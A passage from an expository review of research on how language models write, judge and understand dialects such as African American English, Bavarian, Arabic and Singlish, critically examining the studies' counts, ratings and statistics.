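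A language model can do the labelling, but not reliably. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to look for habitual "be" in 100 short excerpts, it found all 12 that contained it but wrongly flagged another 12, so its accuracy was 88 percent but its precision was only 50 percent. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (2025) also found that unrelated features of a text influence models' judgements. Researchers can also use rules so strict that nearly every match is real, and treat the count as a minimum, as *DiaLLM* (2026) does for several varieties of English.

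The null copula figures are the least reliable. At 96 percent accuracy, the program makes 400 errors per 10,000 sentences, which is more than the 355 hits in the human interviews. The ten most common subjects in those hits include "him" and "me". AAE speakers say "he a teacher", not "him a teacher", and they almost never leave out "am". The program was probably flagging standard sentences such as "I saw him running" and "it made me proud".

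This would explain why the program found nearly twice as many missing copulas in GPT-4o-mini's life stories as in the human interviews, even though the stories contain almost no "ain't" and very little negative concord. None of the model's missing copulas had "he", "she" or "they" as the subject, although AAE speakers often drop the verb there. Most of them may well be standard English. The counts of perfective "done" in the tweets also seem unreliable, because "hair" and "work" are among its ten most common subjects, and people who tweet about getting their hair done are not using the AAE construction.

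### Longer sentences

Counting per sentence is also a problem because longer sentences have more room for a feature. GPT-4o-mini's interview sentences average 92 characters, compared with 60 in CORAAL. (The paper gives the size of this model's interview corpus in "word tokens", but it must mean characters, as for the other corpora, or the average sentence would have 92 words.) Per character, GPT-4o-mini's surplus of null copulas falls from 79 percent to 16 percent, even without removing the false hits. Its use of habitual "be" drops further below the human rate, from 39 percent of that rate to 25 percent.

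Gemma's tweets, by contrast, have shorter sentences than the human ones, averaging 26 characters compared with 35. Gemma uses "ain't" 17 percent less than the human writers per sentence, but 13 percent more per character. For habitual "be", the figures are 19 percent less and 10 percent more. Small differences like these shouldn't count as evidence of underuse or overuse.

To check the human figures, Dunlap and McCoy drew ten random samples and found similar rates in all of them. This shows that the rates are stable but not that they are accurate, because a detector makes the same kinds of mistakes in every sample. Dunlap and McCoy also seem to have mixed up their datasets in this check. They say the samples come from CORAAL, but the rate of "ain't" in them is about 2.4 per hundred sentences, which matches the tweets (2.42) and not the CORAAL interviews (0.85).

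The results for "ain't" are the most trustworthy because a program can easily detect a single word. GPT-4o-mini used it in 7 of almost 98,000 interview sentences. Even after correcting for length, Gemma used it 2.6 times as often as speakers did in the interviews, and Llama used it 3 times as often in the tweets. These results alone show that the models' errors go in both directions and depend on the genre. GPT-4o-mini's lack of negative concord in the interviews and Llama's lack of habitual "be" in the tweets are probably also real, since both gaps are very large.

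The apparent surplus of null copulas and most of the comparison by subject should be set aside. The interview results also don't show what the models were able to write. GPT-4o-mini used "ain't" in more than 1 percent of its tweet sentences, but the interview prompt gave it no clear reason to use the word. Text that uses dialect features at the wrong rates may also still sound right to readers, since Black Americans in the study by Sandoval and colleagues rated suitably prompted model text about as authentic as transcripts of real speech.

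### The same life story

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten generated interviews and a sample of 250 tweets from each model. They found few problems with the topics of the tweets, but the interviews repeatedly described speakers who grew up poor in dangerous neighbourhoods, often with one parent, and got out through basketball or the army. In one of Gemma's stories, the mother "worked her tail off at the post office" and the father "wasn't always around". Llama's stories included drug dealers on the corners and sirens in the night. Each model also reused many phrases across its stories.

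Some passages were more appreciative, showing pride in Black history and describing speakers who gave back to their community through activism or mentoring. Dunlap and McCoy report that the models also expressed pride in AAVE, but the line they quote from Llama is about "our history, our traditions, our people" and doesn't mention language.

It is hard to tell from this how strong the stereotyping is. Ten stories per model are few, and a life story tends to include hardship and triumph whoever the speaker is. Dunlap and McCoy did not ask the models for a white speaker's life story, or count how often the people in CORAAL talk about poverty and crime. Still, the sameness is a problem. Any one of these lives could be real, but a community also includes people like Esther, the better-paid woman in Mitchell-Kernan's study, so repeating one plot would misrepresent it even if the grammar were perfect.

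GPT-4o-mini's writing was unusually positive in tone. Dunlap and McCoy measured tone with VADER, a program that scores sentences from −1 to +1 according to the emotional words in them. The average score was 0.135 for the human text, 0.146 for Gemma, 0.160 for Llama and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini. The share of clearly positive sentences (above 0.5) was almost 20 percentage points higher for GPT-4o-mini than for humans. Dunlap and McCoy describe the combination of grim circumstances and a cheerful tone as melodrama with a lesson.

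Part of the difference may come from VADER, which adds up the scores of the words before scaling the total. Long sentences therefore reach 0.5 more easily, and GPT-4o-mini writes the longest ones. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) warns that emotion-recognition systems may misread AAE because their training data mostly reflects standard English. VADER uses a word list instead of training, but it could also misread AAE, which is much more common in the human text than in GPT-4o-mini's interviews.

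### What happens when the prompt doesn't mention dialect

De Timmerman and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking models to continue real conversations. They took 100 five-turn passages from CORAAL and asked GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two smaller models from 2025, to write the next turn. The prompt did not mention AAE or dialect, but it included a one-line summary of what the speaker said next, so that the real and generated turns would have the same content. Each model wrote 50 versions of every turn.

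A separate program, trained on CORAAL by other researchers, then checked the turns for five AAE features. It found at least one in 14 percent of the real turns, 7.5 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's and 7.1 percent of Gemini's, or 5.0 percent when Gemini reasoned before answering. The null copula appeared in 6 percent of the real turns and 2 to 3 percent of the models'. "Is" or "was" with a plural subject, as in "they was", appeared in 5 percent of the real turns and about 2 percent of the models'.

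The human figure comes from only 100 real turns, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 9 to 22 percent. Even the low end is above all three model figures, but the size of the gap is unclear. The program may also detect AAE more readily in CORAAL speech, which it was trained on, than in model text. Still, the matched content makes this a fairer comparison than one between a life story and an interview, and the models again use less AAE than the speakers when nobody asks for it.

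The features were also unevenly distributed across conversations, which a single overall rate would not show. In 61 of the 100 conversations, GPT-4.1 mini used none of them in any of its 50 attempts. In a few others, a model used at least one in nearly every attempt.

Another approach is to measure which wording a model considers more likely. Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, tested six models with downloadable weights, among them Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B. They split tweets from TwitterAAE into a beginning and a continuation, and had Gemini 3 Flash translate both parts into standard English. For a beginning in AAE, they then calculated

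b = log P(AAE continuation) − log P(standard continuation)

where each P is the probability that the model assigns to that continuation. A negative b means that the model favours the standard even though the text so far is in AAE. All six models preferred standard continuations. In a multiple-choice version, five of the six continued "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" and not with "Imma stay in my room". The bias towards the standard was strongest in sentences with features such as negative concord.

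However, Wu and colleagues compared human-written tweets with machine translations, and language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text. Tweets also contain unusual spellings that lower their probability regardless of grammar. Some of the preference could therefore be for tidier text in general. Testing the models on machine-written AAE and standard continuations would help separate this from a preference for standard English.

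### What happens when the prompt names the group

A model that varies its language too little can vary it too much when told whom to imitate. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave GPT-5 and three open models the first 25 words of Reddit posts and YouTube captions and asked them to write the rest. The researchers compared the models' completions with the originals on 94 measures, such as word length and the share of pronouns. The original writers came from online communities that the researchers classed as poorer, such as a forum on saving money, or richer, such as groups for people who golf or sail.

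The richer writers on Reddit used slightly longer words than the poorer ones. Given only the opening words of a post, the models wrote words of similar length for both groups. When the prompt also named the writer's social class, all four models exaggerated the difference, using shorter words than the real poorer writers and longer words than the real richer ones. Mistral and Qwen, two of the open models, also wrote longer posts for the richer group, whose real posts were shorter.

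Bassignana and colleagues inferred people's class from the topics they discussed, so some of the differences may come from the topics, such as debt or golf, rather than from class. The study also doesn't test dialect grammar. But Dunlap and McCoy's interview prompt also named a social group, and the stereotyped biographies are the kind of exaggeration one would expect from such a prompt.

### Bavarian, Arabic and Singlish

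Researchers on other languages have seldom compared models with speech corpora in this way, and their tests are often more basic. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), a native speaker examined 100 question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated in Bavarian. Seventy percent of the questions were in Standard German, compared with 6 percent of the answers. Many of the other texts had only one dialect word, the wrong auxiliary verb or an article of the wrong gender. There is little point in measuring exactly how often the model uses a dialect feature when it often fails to write in the dialect or gets the grammar wrong.

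*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) covers 16 models and 16 Arabic dialects. Several models often translated English into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, even when the prompt asked for a dialect. Results were very uneven, and GPT-4.1-mini and Jais-2-70B, a model specialised in Arabic, did best. Naming the dialect in the prompt generally helped a lot. The automatic scores were unreliable because they compare a translation with a single reference text, and Arabic dialects have no fixed spelling, so a correct translation can score badly. One of the measures, COMET, also tends to favour text that resembles Modern Standard Arabic.

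In *Stylistic Evolution and LLM Neutrality in Singlish Language*, Foo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large corpus of text messages in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into groups, to distinguish real messages from those written by four small, older models. If the two were alike, it would be right 50 percent of the time. With the best of four prompts for each model, its accuracy ranged from 74 percent (for Mistral) to 84 percent (for a small DeepSeek model). The weakest outputs were plain standard English, such as "Okay, so you're going to go out later." Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from message length rather than dialect, since length was its best clue when it compared real messages from different years.

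When the comparison text was written matters for AAE as well. The classifier told apart real Singlish messages written one year apart only 58 percent of the time, but messages written nine years apart 73 percent of the time. The tweets in TwitterAAE are mostly from 2013, more than a decade before the models that Dunlap and McCoy compared with them, so even a model that wrote exactly like AAE speakers of 2024 might not match the tweets.

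### Is the gap specific to dialect?

Models also differ from people in standard English. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared human news writing, including New York Times articles, with news text from two generations of language models. People used a clearly wider range of grammatical constructions than any of the models and more often attributed statements to someone, as in "Critics said". Some of the mismatch in AAE may therefore arise because models write in a narrower range of ways in general. Measuring how much is specific to the dialect would require repeating Dunlap and McCoy's comparison in standard English with the same models, which they did not do.

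Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones. The closest test of models from late 2026 looks at language learners who mix two languages rather than at dialect speakers. For *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded 39 Korean students practising English with a chatbot. The students used some Korean in 7.2 percent of their utterances. When asked to play such students, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol switched to Korean in 76 percent of its turns and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73 percent. Korean has its own script, so the switches can be counted without an error-prone grammar detector.

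The simulated students also switched in different places and for different reasons. Among real students, 96 percent of switches were within a sentence, compared with 49 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 68 percent for Gemini. Real students most often switched to name something Korean, such as a dish or a holiday. This was the reason for 44 percent of their switches, 16 percent of Gemini's and 1 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The figures on reasons are rough, because GPT-6.1 Sol assigned the reasons for the simulated switches, and it was right only about 72 percent of the time on real ones.

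Ignorance of how people mix languages is probably not the whole explanation. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, gave models real sentences by bilinguals in 11 language pairs, each with a slightly altered version. Larger models more consistently gave the real sentence the higher probability. This test covers where a switch can occur, but imitating bilinguals also requires knowing how often to switch. Park and colleagues added a list of learners' reasons for switching, with examples, to the prompt. Gemini then made 89 percent of its switches within a sentence, close to the real figure, but it still switched in 75 percent of its turns.

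## Does the output sound right to the people who speak the dialect?

Speakers of a dialect might accept a text that uses "ain't" three times too often, or reject one that uses every feature at the right rate, so researchers have to ask them. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked speakers of ten varieties of English to rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. The varieties were standard American and standard British English, AAE, and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore.

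GPT-3.5 replied almost entirely in standard English unless the prompt asked for something else. The African American English messages contained 63 instances of the dialect's distinctive features, and the replies contained 2. For standard American English, the figures were 295 and 230.

Each speaker then rated twelve replies on five-point scales for qualities such as naturalness, condescension and stereotyping. Six were ordinary replies from GPT-3.5. The other six came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with instructions to match the style and tone of the message. Speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties rated the ordinary replies as 19 percent more stereotyping, 25 percent more demeaning and 8 percent less natural than speakers of the two standard varieties did. These percentages compare average ratings, not shares of replies. A rise from 1.6 to 2.0, for example, is 25 percent, so most of the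 replies may still have been harmless. AAE speakers, however, did not find the ordinary replies more stereotyping.

Imitation made the stereotyping worse. For the eight varieties, it rose by 10 percent when GPT-3.5 imitated the message, and GPT-4's imitations scored another 14 percent higher. The paper's summary gives 18 percent for GPT-4 because it includes the standard varieties, where the rise was 39 percent. GPT-4 apparently exaggerated American and British English too. Imitation reduced how well replies showed understanding of the message only for GPT-3.5, although the summary describes this as a general effect. GPT-4's imitations scored higher for comprehension than even GPT-3.5's ordinary replies. Fleisig and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so its results combine the effects of imitation and a newer model.

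The speakers' comments varied widely. One Singaporean found a reply in "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy, while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". One AAE speaker was disturbed that a chatbot would reproduce AAE at all, an objection that better grammar would not resolve. The study included no replies written by people, so it can't show how a real Singaporean's reply would have scored.

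### Real speech as a yardstick

Sandoval and colleagues made that comparison for AAE. They took the openings of passages from CORAAL interviews, AAE tweets and public radio interviews, which served as the sample of standard English. They followed each opening with either the real continuation or one written by GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B or Mixtral. For the CORAAL interviews and the tweets, they prompted the models to write in AAE and gave them two to five real examples.

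The 228 Black American annotators did not know who or what had written each continuation. They made 8,654 judgements on 1,357 texts, each time saying how far they agreed with one of six statements. The table gives the average answers on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the human text.

| Statement | Interviews: human | GPT | Llama | Mixtral | Tweets: human | GPT | Llama | Mixtral | Radio: human |
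|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains AAE features | 0.18 | 1.18* | 0.86* | 0.72 | −0.57 | 0.99* | 0.57* | 0.66* | −0.55 |
| a Black American would say it | 0.39 | 1.01* | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.30 | 0.79* | 0.22 | 0.37* | 0.15 |
| a white American would say it | −0.23 | −0.83* | −0.74 | −0.49 | −0.65 | −1.07 | −0.96 | −1.06 | 0.83 |
| sounds like mockery of AAE | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14* | −0.20 | −1.47 |
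| offensive from a chatbot | −0.78 | −0.86 | −0.53 | −0.86 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.07* | −0.55 | −1.48 |
| coherent continuation | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.99 |

Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as transcripts of real speech. The annotators accepted most of it, and on average they rated only Llama's tweets as mocking, and only slightly. But the human text was a low standard. The annotators saw as little AAE in the human tweets as in the radio interviews. They also rated the CORAAL interviews only slightly higher than the radio interviews for sounding like something a Black American would say, and the difference was not significant. Many Black Americans also speak standard English, so a text with no dialect in it could score well on that rating.

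Short extracts of real AAE often contain little that marks them as AAE. A linguist checked the 100 CORAAL passages that De Timmerman and colleagues used and found none of the five AAE features under study in 37 of them. An annotator who saw no AAE in a real continuation may therefore have been right.

Without the examples in the prompt, all three models ignored the instructions, refused, or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. So the result applies to models given real AAE in the prompt, which few users would supply. The annotators had to be familiar with AAE but did not have to speak it.

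### Why a tie is hard to prove

For the interviews, none of the models' scores for mockery or offensiveness differed significantly from those of the human text. This does not show that the texts were equally acceptable, because the study was small and could easily have missed a real difference. Each average in the table comes from only about 120 ratings, and the researchers set a stricter significance threshold because they made ten comparisons for each statement. As a result, no gap below 0.6 points was significant, though six in ten annotators moving one step along the scale would produce a gap that large.

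Llama's interview continuations, for example, scored 0.42 points higher for mockery than the human ones. A confidence interval gives the range of true differences that would fit this result:

d ± 2.81 × s × √(2/n)

In this formula, d is the observed difference, n is the number of ratings of each kind of text, s is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and 2.81 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval corrected for ten comparisons. The paper prints a margin beside each average, but some of these margins are above 2, which is too large for a standard deviation on this scale. An s of about 1.4 would fit the pattern of significant results. The interval is then −0.1 to 0.9, so the true difference could be zero or as large as the gap for Llama's tweets.

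The direction of the differences suggests they are not all chance. In all six comparisons on interviews and tweets, the models' text scored higher for mockery than the human text. On the radio interviews, where the models wrote standard English, all three scored lower. The six comparisons share the same human texts, so they aren't independent. Still, the models may tend to caricature the dialect slightly, an effect the separate tests were too weak to detect.

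To show that two kinds of text are equally acceptable, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter and then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. If that gap were 0.2 points and the standard deviation 1.4, they would need about 840 ratings of each kind of text for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger gap, even if the texts were equally acceptable. That is seven times as many as in this study.

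### More dialect than the speakers

GPT's interview continuations scored a full point higher than the human ones for containing AAE features, and its tweets scored 1.56 points higher. If the aim is to write as speakers do, scoring too high is as much a failure as scoring too low. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers might find the extra dialect excessive. The ratings don't show whether speakers do, because someone who strongly agrees that a text contains AAE features may think it has the right amount or far too much. Some of the surplus also comes from the task, since the models had instructions to write AAE while the people in the interviews were just talking.

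The paper reproduces three continuations that drew the strongest possible objection from an annotator. Mixtral's uses "wuz", "tuh" and "mah" throughout, although most of its grammar is standard. Most Americans pronounce "was" as "wuz" anyway, so the spelling doesn't show the speaker's accent and only makes the speaker look uneducated. Llama's turns a conversation about a school and a rental house into a speech about struggle and resilience. One annotator took each of these as mockery.

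The third, by GPT, includes "the teachers, they be lookin' out for the kids". The habitual "be" is correct, but an annotator would have been offended to hear the passage from a chatbot. The paper does not give the reason, which might have been the amount of dialect, the cheerful talk of celebrating "our culture", or the thought of a machine talking this way. These are extreme cases, but they show that annotators can object to a text even when its grammar is correct.

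### Would you say this yourself?

*Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* reports a Bavarian survey in which 76 dialect speakers read ten short answers to questions. They rated from 0 to 3 whether each answer was in dialect and whether it was authentic, meaning that they would say it themselves. GPT-4o-mini had written nine of the answers, and a native speaker had translated the tenth. The model's answers averaged 1.1 for dialect and 1.4 for authenticity, while the human translation scored 2.5 and 1.8.

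The researchers chose the nine GPT-4o-mini answers to illustrate different faults, so the averages don't represent the model's usual Bavarian. They considered six of the answers poor, two middling and one good. One answer was entirely in Standard German, and another used "sabbeln", a northern German word for blabbering.

Even so, the human answer scored only 0.4 points higher for authenticity, although it scored far higher for dialect. Its content may partly explain the small gap. Asked "Have you ever cooked duck?", the speaker replies "I kimm mid de Entn klar. Entspann di." ("I can handle the ducks. Relax.") Many people would never answer so brusquely in any dialect. The translation also reflects the speech of one person from the border between Upper and Lower Bavaria, and people elsewhere use other forms. Bavarian has no standard spelling, so some readers may also have disliked the spelling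 used.

A score of 3 was therefore not a realistic target, and 1.8 from a single sentence is a poor estimate of how Bavarian produced by humans would score. The answer that most speakers said they would use was one of the model's, "I hab's vergessen" ("I forgot"). It has only one dialect word, but it is short and everyone needs to say it sometimes.

The speakers also judged that five of the ten answers contained dialect, even though one of the five misused "ma" ("we") and another had "gseh" for "seen", which the researchers call pseudo-dialect. The speakers were evidently recognising attempts at Bavarian without necessarily approving the grammar. GPT-4o-mini's larger set of Bavarian questions and answers repeatedly mentions beer, pretzels and traditional inns, which never come up in its Standard German set.

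### Arabic, and English from a rulebook

Ratings of Arabic translations show that a model can convey the meaning well but miss the dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* reports a manual evaluation of 100 sentences, with separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and for how well the translation matched Egyptian Arabic. EuroLLM-9B scored 93 for accuracy but only 36 for dialect. Jais-2-70B scored 95 for accuracy and 99 for dialect, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 for both.

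*Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) found a similar contrast when native Saudi speakers rated each model's answers to 40 prompts. AceGPT, an Arabic model, scored 90 percent for doing the task but 29 percent for correct dialect. An Arabic model with extra training on Saudi dialect scored 69 percent for dialect. Neither evaluation included ratings of human text, so it isn't clear how close 69 percent is to what a Saudi writer would score.

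Text can also follow documented rules and still sound wrong. Developers often create dialect text by applying features from eWAVE, a database of the grammatical features linguists have found in different varieties of English. For *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026), native-speaker annotators, many of them linguists, checked text made this way and found it exaggerated and often old-fashioned. One supposedly Irish sentence began "Thou have any tips", and the Irish annotators called "thou" archaic. When the annotators rated how common each feature is today, their ratings matched eWAVE's only 34 percent of the time.

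Oh and colleagues then had language models rewrite conversations using vocabulary, spelling and grammar that the annotators had approved. Annotators found the results more natural than text from earlier methods in 98.8 percent of comparisons. This shows that speakers' advice helps a great deal, but it doesn't show that the results match real speech, because the earlier methods produced phrases as unnatural as "Thou have any tips".

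### Why ratings and corpus counts disagree

Dunlap and McCoy's corpus comparison and the study by Sandoval and colleagues both tested GPT-4o-mini. In the corpus comparison, the model almost never used "ain't" in its interviews, but Sandoval and colleagues' annotators saw more AAE in its interview text than in real interview text. The simplest explanation is that the prompts differed, since only Sandoval and colleagues asked for AAE in the interviews and gave the model examples of it.

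The prompts can't fully explain why ratings and counts differ, because the two would differ even for the same text. The continuations have at most about 125 words, or roughly ten sentences. If speakers use habitual "be" in 30 of every 10,000 sentences, it will appear in about 3 percent of such passages, and a model that used it three times too often would put it in about 9 percent. A reader who saw eight passages from each would probably find no habitual "be" in the speakers' passages and at most one in the model's, and so could not notice the difference. But the same reader would notice "Girl, you ain't seen nothin' yet!", the opening of the GPT passage that offended an annotator.

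Readers can therefore approve a text for its striking features even when its grammar is wrong for the dialect. They are less likely to notice when a dialect feature is missing, as when the text keeps an "is" that a speaker would have left out, because the full form is grammatical too. Bender's listeners showed some unconscious sensitivity to where "is" is left out, but the evidence was weak, and none of these studies tested whether annotators have that sensitivity when they read.

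Readers also respond to things other than dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist, who was not an AAE speaker, choose the more plausible of two model-written turns in 200 trials. The linguist preferred GPT-4.1 mini's turns to Gemini's about three-quarters of the time, but they were also longer, and the linguist chose the longer turn in 72 percent of the trials that didn't end in a tie. Readers may also find tidy text easier to like. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, the models' continuations scored higher for coherence than the human ones on both interviews and tweets, though not significantly.

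A transcript puts human speech at a disadvantage to model output because it omits accent and rhythm but keeps hesitations and adds marks for overlapping speech or deleted names. Sandoval and colleagues warn that these marks may have confused readers. A model produces text meant to be read, so it can show the dialect through spelling and grammar.

The wording of the question also affects scores. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) reports a test of computer-generated English speech with and without a Japanese accent. Listeners' scores shifted when the researchers asked about "human-likeness" instead of "naturalness". The accented voice scored lower even when listeners had to judge how natural it was as non-native speech. Japanese listeners consistently rated it higher than native English speakers did. Labov's worry that people judge by the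 standard may apply to written dialect too.

Speakers disagree, and an average score can hide this. An average of 0 could mean that everyone was undecided or that half the annotators loved the text and half hated it. In the Bavarian survey, opinions on authenticity were mixed for nearly every answer, and Upper Bavarians gave higher ratings than Lower Bavarians.

One study could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would have the same models write with and without examples, then count the features by hand and show the counted passages to speakers. They would also ask speakers to rate real interviews and two altered versions of them. One version would triple the rate of habitual "be". The other would omit the copula as often as the original, but in places where speakers seldom omit it. If speakers rated the altered versions as highly as the originals, their approval of model text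 would be weak evidence that its rates or constraints were right.

Some participants would read transcripts of the passages and others would hear them, to measure how the transcript affects the ratings. The same speakers would read both the human and the model passages aloud. The rating scale would run from "too little dialect" through "about right" to "too much", so that exaggerated dialect could not earn a higher score. Each passage would be rated by several people from the original speaker's place and generation, and by people from elsewhere. The researchers could then tell a bad passage from one that raters disagree about.

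### Language models as judges

Hiring speakers to rate replies is expensive, so many researchers have a language model do it. This seems to work best when the rater only has to judge whether a reply is in dialect. *TELEVAL* (2025), a test of Chinese speech models, measures whether they adapt to the user's dialect. Its three human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another (0.934 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), and the scores from two model judges correlated with theirs at more than 0.73.

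The evidence on quality is thinner. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a model judge's average scores for Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic were mostly within a point of people's average scores. But the scores covered adequacy and fluency, not authenticity, and the gap was larger for the weakest of the three models. GPT-5-nano's scores for the Egyptian translations correlated closely with human scores, but that comparison covered only four models, and one of them, EuroLLM, was so far behind the others that a judge could have achieved a high correlation just by noticing that.

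Results from less widely used languages are more worrying. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a language of Russia related to Turkish. The judges' scores for whether a text was proper Bashkir had almost no correlation with the speakers' scores (0.16). The judges rated GPT-2, a model from 2019, slightly above a much newer Russian model, while the speakers gave the newer model 3.82 and GPT-2 2.33.

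A judge that is unreliable on single texts can still be useful for ranking models, because its errors partly cancel out over many texts. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes one comparison in which a model judge and people had low agreement in Bengali and Odia but produced similar overall rankings of chatbots. This may not carry over to dialects of English, because Bengali and Odia are separate languages and models have been trained on far less text in them.

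Automatic measures can contradict one another too. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal activity of two Arabic models to steer them towards particular dialects. As they steered more strongly towards Moroccan Arabic, a program that identifies dialects scored the output higher, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its quality lower.

Model judges may also prefer a text because they are told a person wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and language models compared two Cockney versions of a text, one by a human writer and one by a model. With correct labels, the model judges chose the machine's version as more authentic in only 9 of 39 cases, and one praised the human's "deep commitment to representing the Cockney accent". When the researchers swapped the labels, the judges reversed their preference, and one called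 the human version, now labeled as the model's, "caricatured". Human raters' choices shifted by only about 12 percentage points. Hiding the labels would remove this bias, but verdicts that depend so heavily on labels are probably not based on a firm knowledge of how Cockney sounds.

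## Does a model that understands a dialect also know how to use it?

People often understand a dialect that they can't speak. Four of the listeners in Bender's experiment knew AAE without speaking it, and William Raspberry presumably understood real cab drivers. Language models can have the same kind of gap, so it helps to separate four abilities. A model might recognise Rickford's sentence "She BIN married" as AAE. It might understand the sentence, and so answer correctly that she is still married. It might know facts about it, such as that stressed "BIN" marks something that began long ago. And it might produce such sentences itself, where and when speakers would.

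A model can do well at one of these abilities and badly at another. In De Timmerman and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini identified every habitual "be" but also flagged many false ones, and the turns it wrote contained AAE features about half as often as the speakers' turns. Understanding is the easiest of the four abilities to score because a question can have a single right answer.

### Questions asked in dialect

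In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from accounting to religion. A program called Multi-VALUE rewrote the questions in six dialects by applying grammatical rules from eWAVE, turning "She is always studying" into "She always be studying", for example. The answer options stayed in standard English.

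The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, for two of the dialects. The rows marked "known" cover only questions the model answered correctly in standard English.

| Dialect and questions | BoolQ: Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini | MMLU: Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, all | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| AAE, known | −14.1 | −8.1 | −5.0 | −15.6 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
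| Singaporean, all | −4.8 | −5.6 | −3.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Singaporean, known | −16.7 | −11.8 | −7.7 | −21.6 | −10.1 | −11.2 |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the larger drops, which their text gives as 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU, slightly less than in their tables. They reason that a model which answers the standard version correctly can answer the question, so a wrong answer to the dialect version is a failure of service. But these drops are measured only on questions the model got right in the standard version, so accuracy starts at 100 percent and can only fall. If a model is guessing, any change of wording will turn some lucky guesses into wrong answers.

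Gemma's results on MMLU show how much this matters. It answered 34 percent of the standard questions correctly, not far above the 25 percent it would get by guessing. By the paper's counts, about 590 of its correct answers became wrong with the AAE wording, and about 610 wrong ones became right. GPT-4o-mini's loss on BoolQ is more convincing, since about 400 correct answers became wrong and only about 220 wrong ones became right. Dialect made this model less accurate, but by 2 or 3 points overall, not 5 to 11. Rewording the questions in standard English would show how many answers change even without dialect.

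Some of the drops over all questions are also misleading. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini lost 6 points on MMLU in Chicano English, but this figure comes from comparing its score on 6,772 reworded questions with its standard score on 11,672 questions. When both scores cover the same 6,772 questions, the loss is about 1 point.

### Is rule-generated dialect the right test?

Multi-VALUE's developers had speakers of several dialects check its output, but it can still produce strange text. It turned one MMLU question into "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval for a population proportion." A speaker might say "y'all gotta" to friends, but probably not in a statistics exam. As a stress test, the program also uses uncommon features more often than speakers do. Its text therefore uses dialect features at the wrong rates and often in the wrong situations, so a model may get a question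 wrong because the wording is odd rather than because it is in dialect. Annotators for Oh and colleagues had similar complaints about text made from eWAVE.

Real dialect may be harder for models, though. According to Pan and colleagues, *One Language, Many Gaps* (2024), a study of AAE in reasoning tasks, found larger drops in performance with text written by people than with text generated by Multi-VALUE. People who write in a dialect can change the vocabulary and spelling as well as the grammar. So rule-generated text may be too hard in one respect and too easy in others, and it isn't clear whether it is too hard or too easy overall.

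Most of the questions also require little knowledge of the dialect. Anyone who knows some physics can answer "Alpha emission a type of what?" Leaving out the copula before a noun phrase lowered the three models' scores by an average of 1 point on the questions where the rule applied, and using "ain't" for "isn't" or "aren't" also lowered them by about 1 point. The most harmful rule replaced "there" with "it", as in "How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?", and lowered scores by 3 points. So the models could mostly handle "ain't" in a question, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, almost never used the word in Dunlap and McCoy's interviews.

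A better test of grammar would use questions whose answers depend on grammar. For example, researchers could give a model the sentence "Bruce be running" and ask whether Bruce is necessarily running right now. The words "Bruce" and "running" alone aren't enough to tell, and someone who read "be" as a careless "is" would get the answer wrong.

### Defining a word and supplying it

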